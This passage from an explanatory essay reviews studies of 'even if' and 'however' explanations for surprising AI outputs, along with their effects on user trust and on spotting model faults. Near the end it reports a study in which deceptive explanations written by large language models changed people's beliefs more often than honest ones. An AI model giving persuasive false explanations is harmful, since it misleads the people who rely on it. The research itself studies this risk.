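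When only the outcome was surprising, people clearly preferred the "however" text. The last row is closest to a semifactual, because it is about a feature that one would expect to matter but that made no difference. People had no reliable preference in this case. When the outcome was also surprising, they preferred the longer text for childcare but not for telecommunications. So being told that an expected influence was absent did not appeal to people much by itself. The evidence is thin, especially for childcare, and Maruf and colleagues note that this result does not fit well with an earlier study by Biran and McKeown, in which people were more satisfied with an explanation of an unexpected influence than with none.

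The ratings also depended on whether participants had guessed the prediction. These are averages on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Right guess, basic | Right guess, "however" | Wrong or no guess, basic | Wrong or no guess, "however" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare: helps me understand | 3.20 | 3.61 | 2.66 | 3.61 |
| Childcare: willing to act on it | 3.41 | 3.64 | 2.87 | 3.40 |
| Telecommunications: helps me understand | 3.35 | 3.45 | 3.25 | 3.62 |
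| Telecommunications: willing to act on it | 3.17 | 3.14 | 2.83 | 3.25 |

In the childcare cases, people found the basic explanation much less helpful when the prediction surprised them, but their rating of the "however" text stayed at 3.61. The extra text seems to have prevented a drop in the rating rather than raised it. People who had guessed right were also more likely to find irrelevant, misleading or contradictory material in the longer text than in the basic one. Readers of Elizabeth's exam story reacted similarly when "even so" introduced an unsurprising ending.

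Maruf and colleagues conclude that these explanations are especially valuable when a prediction differs from what the person expected. The averages are all consistent with this, but the researchers tested expected and unexpected predictions separately and did not report a test of whether the benefit was reliably larger for one than for the other. For telecommunications, the difference in rated understanding was not reliable in either case. Participants did not have to predict the tree's output for another child, so they may have felt that they understood more without understanding more.

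When the tree had used the feature in question, the "however" text added almost no new facts, because participants had already seen the percentages on the screen. It mainly acknowledged the expectation and connected it to the prediction. This comparison is therefore the closest anyone has come to varying concessive wording on surprising model outputs while holding the facts fixed. The main problem with this interpretation is that the "however" texts were longer, averaging 60 words against 29 for the basic ones, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. Length can't fully explain the preferences, since some of the longer texts were no more popular than the basic ones. Still, a fairer comparison would have repeated the percentages without "one might expect" and "however".

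### Why "problems" predicts a happy customer

Acknowledging that a model's output is odd doesn't explain it. The doctors in Caruana's study needed to hear about intensive care before the asthma rule made sense. Qu and colleagues tested which kinds of information explain why odd-looking words predict the sentiment of product reviews. For example, "problems" predicts a positive review because customers write "no more problems".

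Qu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Amazon reviews of five types of product, and picked out words that strongly predicted a positive or negative review but seemed neutral or seemed to suggest the opposite. Each of the 300 participants considered four such words. For each one, participants judged whether it was a sign of a positive or negative review, described situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and decided whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence.

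Participants worked in six groups of 50. One group had no help. The others had a pie chart showing how many of the reviews with that word were positive, a sample of 50 such reviews, a list of common phrases containing the word, or the pie chart together with either the reviews or the phrases. Without help, people judged the direction correctly half the time, which is no better than guessing. This is how the other groups compared with them:

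| Help given | Direction of the word | Direction, and whether to use the word | Realistic situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | better | better | no reliable difference |
| Reviews | no reliable difference | better | better |
| Phrases | better | just short of reliable | better |
| Reviews and pie chart | better | better | no reliable difference |
| Phrases and pie chart | better | better | better |

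The pie chart helped people reach the right answer quickly, but it didn't reliably help them think of a reason for it. People who saw it also didn't find the system more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than people who had no help. Qu and colleagues warn that figures alone may lead people to accept that a model is doing the right thing without understanding why. Only the phrases and pie chart together reliably improved results on all three measures.

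A semifactual is more like the pie chart than the phrases because it doesn't give the reason. It also conveys less than the pie chart, which shows whether the word counts for or against the output.

People who aren't given a reason for a model's output may invent one. Qu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Schuff and colleagues highlighted random words in reviews and told participants that these words had predicted the sentiment. The participants came up with explanations for the highlighted words. Similarly, a customer who is refused a loan and learns that a smaller one would also have been refused could easily decide that her age or address was the cause.

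For reviews, a phrase or two is often enough to explain a pattern, because any reader knows why a customer would write "installs in minutes" about a car part or "broke within minutes" about a dog toy. Other patterns are harder to explain. The word "Chicago" is a sign that a review of a Chicago hotel is fake, but a list of phrases containing it might not show why. In Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, a large language model turns such clues into descriptions of how fake reviews differ from real ones. A plausible description would be that people who never stayed at the hotel write about the city because they can't describe the room.

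These descriptions predicted which reviews were fake better than descriptions the language model produced from general knowledge. This is a good sign that they reflect something in the data, although it doesn't show that they help a puzzled reader. The result also suggests a way to supply the reason missing from a semifactual. A program could find a true "even if" statement by running the classifier, and a language model could propose a reason for the unchanged output. A developer would have to check the reason separately, because a language model can write a convincing one for almost anything.

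### Guessing what the reader expects

A bank that writes "even if you had asked for $10,000" assumes that the customer thinks $10,000 might have made a difference. Maruf and colleagues made a similar assumption, though they stress that their program finds plausible expectations, not the ones people actually have. They chose every case because it conflicted with a plausible expectation, but their average results imply that participants guessed right in about two-thirds of the childcare cases and over three-quarters of the telecommunications cases. So most of the time, the explanation addressed a surprise that the participant had not felt, at least about the outcome.

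A program can estimate what people expect quite well for single words. Qu and colleagues asked a language model whether each of 600 words sounded positive or negative, and its answers correlated at 0.91 with those of their participants. But people largely agree about what "terrible" means, while two customers of the same bank may have very different ideas about what it looks for, and the bank doesn't know what those ideas are.

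It may be worth guessing what a person would choose before explaining an AI's choice to them. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Gajos and colleagues, 2025) argues that people want to know why an AI's choice differs from their own, while most systems only justify the AI's choice. Its method predicts the person's likely choice and explains how the AI's differs. In an experiment with 628 people, those who read these explanations became better at making decisions on their own than those who read explanations that only justified the AI's choice.

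That result is stronger than a high rating because it concerns what people could do afterwards, but it doesn't transfer directly to "even if" explanations. The explanations that produced it tell people what is wrong with the choice they were about to make. A semifactual can correct a customer's guess about why the bank refused her, but it doesn't offer another reason.

Riveiro and Thill (2021), in *"That's (not) the output I expected!"*, found that knowing what people expect isn't enough to determine which explanation to give them. They showed 181 people the outputs of a text classifier, with an explanation of either why the system had chosen a class or why it had chosen that class and not another. The first kind suited outputs that people expected. Neither kind suited unexpected outputs, although the researchers had thought the second would, and it seemed to contain some of what people needed.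 They did not test semifactuals.

### When the surprising output is wrong

When a person and a model disagree, the person is often right, though all of this assumes that the model is right and the person needs help to see it. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly 90% of the time, a person does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of cases. The model is wrong in 8 of every 26 disagreements (31%), compared with 2 of every 74 agreements (about 3%).

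In this example, an output that surprises the person is about eleven times as likely to be wrong as one that doesn't. If the person were as accurate as the model, the model would be wrong in half of their disagreements. An explanation that makes surprising outputs easier to accept will therefore mainly affect the cases where the model makes most of its mistakes.

In Maruf and colleagues' study, the "however" text made people more willing to act on predictions that surprised them, in both the childcare and the telecommunications cases. The researchers count this as a success, but the telecommunications tree was wrong about one customer in five, and the explanations contained nothing about how reliable a particular prediction was. The text could therefore have encouraged people to act on wrong predictions. A fairer measure would be whether people became more willing to act on correct predictions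 and less willing to act on wrong ones.

To reject a wrong output, people need a reason to distrust it. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how 26 people decided when to overrule an AI's prediction. They found that people drew on intuitions about the outcome, the input features and AI's limits. For example, a loan officer might feel sure that an applicant will repay, notice that the model relied on an irrelevant feature, or suspect that its training data included few self-employed people.

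Chen and colleagues compared scores for how much each feature had contributed with examples of similar cases. The scores did not improve people's decisions and made them rely on the AI more when it was wrong. The examples led to better decisions than the scores did, and helped people and the AI together do better than either alone. The study is small, but the difference makes sense. Examples often include what really happened in the similar case, so a person can see whether the model tends to get such cases right. An "even if" sentence gives only what the model would have done. The older systems that retrieved records of real drinkers or patients did give the actual outcome, which may be a reason to prefer recorded cases to invented ones.

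"Even if" explanations could also weaken a useful intuition. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) sets out to test two predictions: that people agree with a model more when they have no intuition of their own, and that those who do have one agree more when the model's explanation fits it. The wording "even if" makes an explanation fit an intuition by acknowledging it. Suppose a loan officer thinks that long employment counts in an applicant's favor, and reads "Even if she had been in her job for ten years, we would have refused her." The officer may take the mention of long employment as a sign that somebody considered it, when a program only filled in a template.

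People do not always give in to unexpected outputs. In Celar and Byrne's experiments, people went on expecting correct decisions from an app that was always wrong. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2023) describes a field experiment at a public employment service, where counselors used a model that predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time. Some counselors also saw how much each feature contributed to the prediction, and they made worse decisions when this explanation showed a feature that conflicted with their beliefs about it. The suggested reason is that the display drew their attention to that feature and away from others that mattered. A semifactual could have the same effect, because it usually mentions a single feature, often one chosen because people expect it to matter.

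The worst case is an explanation that is both persuasive and false. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's minds more often than honest ones. Their experiment used news headlines, and the deceptive explanations supported false conclusions, so it provides little evidence about true "even if" statements. The finding is relevant when a language model writes explanations without running the classifier, because readers may be unable to tell an invented "even if" from a checked one.

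### Faults that an "even if" statement can expose

A true semifactual can also show that a surprising output deserves distrust. For example, the heart-risk tree never uses blood pressure, triglycerides (a type of fat in the blood) or diabetes. Maruf and colleagues' program explains that these factors did not make the predictions more accurate. The tree rated one patient, a 45-year-old non-smoker with optimal HDL cholesterol, as low-risk. It would be true to tell this patient, "Even if you had diabetes, the system would still predict a low risk."

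A cardiologist who read that would probably want to know what was wrong with the system, since diabetes is a well-known cause of heart disease. There may be a harmless explanation. Perhaps few people in the records had diabetes, or the other features already provided most of the same information. But a doctor should find out before using the tree on diabetic patients. The prediction alone would not have prompted the question, because a low risk is what one would expect for a healthy 45-year-old.

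The words "even if" may help here, as well as the fact they introduce. They signal that one would expect diabetes to change the prediction, which is why it is worrying that it doesn't. "Whether or not you have diabetes, the system predicts a low risk" conveys the same fact but makes diabetes sound irrelevant.

Whether the statement exposes the fault depends on who reads it. The patient might take it as good news and conclude that diabetes would not harm his heart. When participants in the heart study asked about changes that would leave the prediction the same, they mainly wanted to keep a low risk, so the people most eager to hear such statements may be the most likely to misread them. A patient would need a second sentence, such as "The system does not take diabetes into account, but diabetes does raise your risk."

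The doctor also needs more than one semifactual. The prediction for the 57-year-old man would also stay the same if he started smoking, yet the tree does use smoking for some patients. Maruf and colleagues' program distinguishes the two cases when someone asks about a single feature. It answers that smoking has no effect "in light of" the man's age, gender and cholesterol levels, but that the system did not use diabetes at all. Ignoring smoking may be reasonable for a man who is already at high risk, while ignoring diabetes applies to every patient and could be a serious defect.

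A developer who suspects such a defect can change the feature for every patient on record and count how many predictions switch. If none do, the model probably ignores the feature. If the model is a decision tree, the developer can read the tree to see whether it uses the feature. Neither check requires an "even if" explanation. These explanations are more useful to someone who has no access to the model and does not yet suspect a defect, such as a doctor who sees one patient at a time.

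Nobody appears to have tested whether "even if" statements help doctors or anyone else find more faults in a model. An experiment could show people predictions from two models, one that ignores an important feature and one that uses it properly, with or without "even if" statements, and ask which model they would trust with the next patient. The statements would be helping people judge if they raised trust in the sound model and lowered it in the faulty one. If they raised trust in both equally, they would only be making people more compliant.
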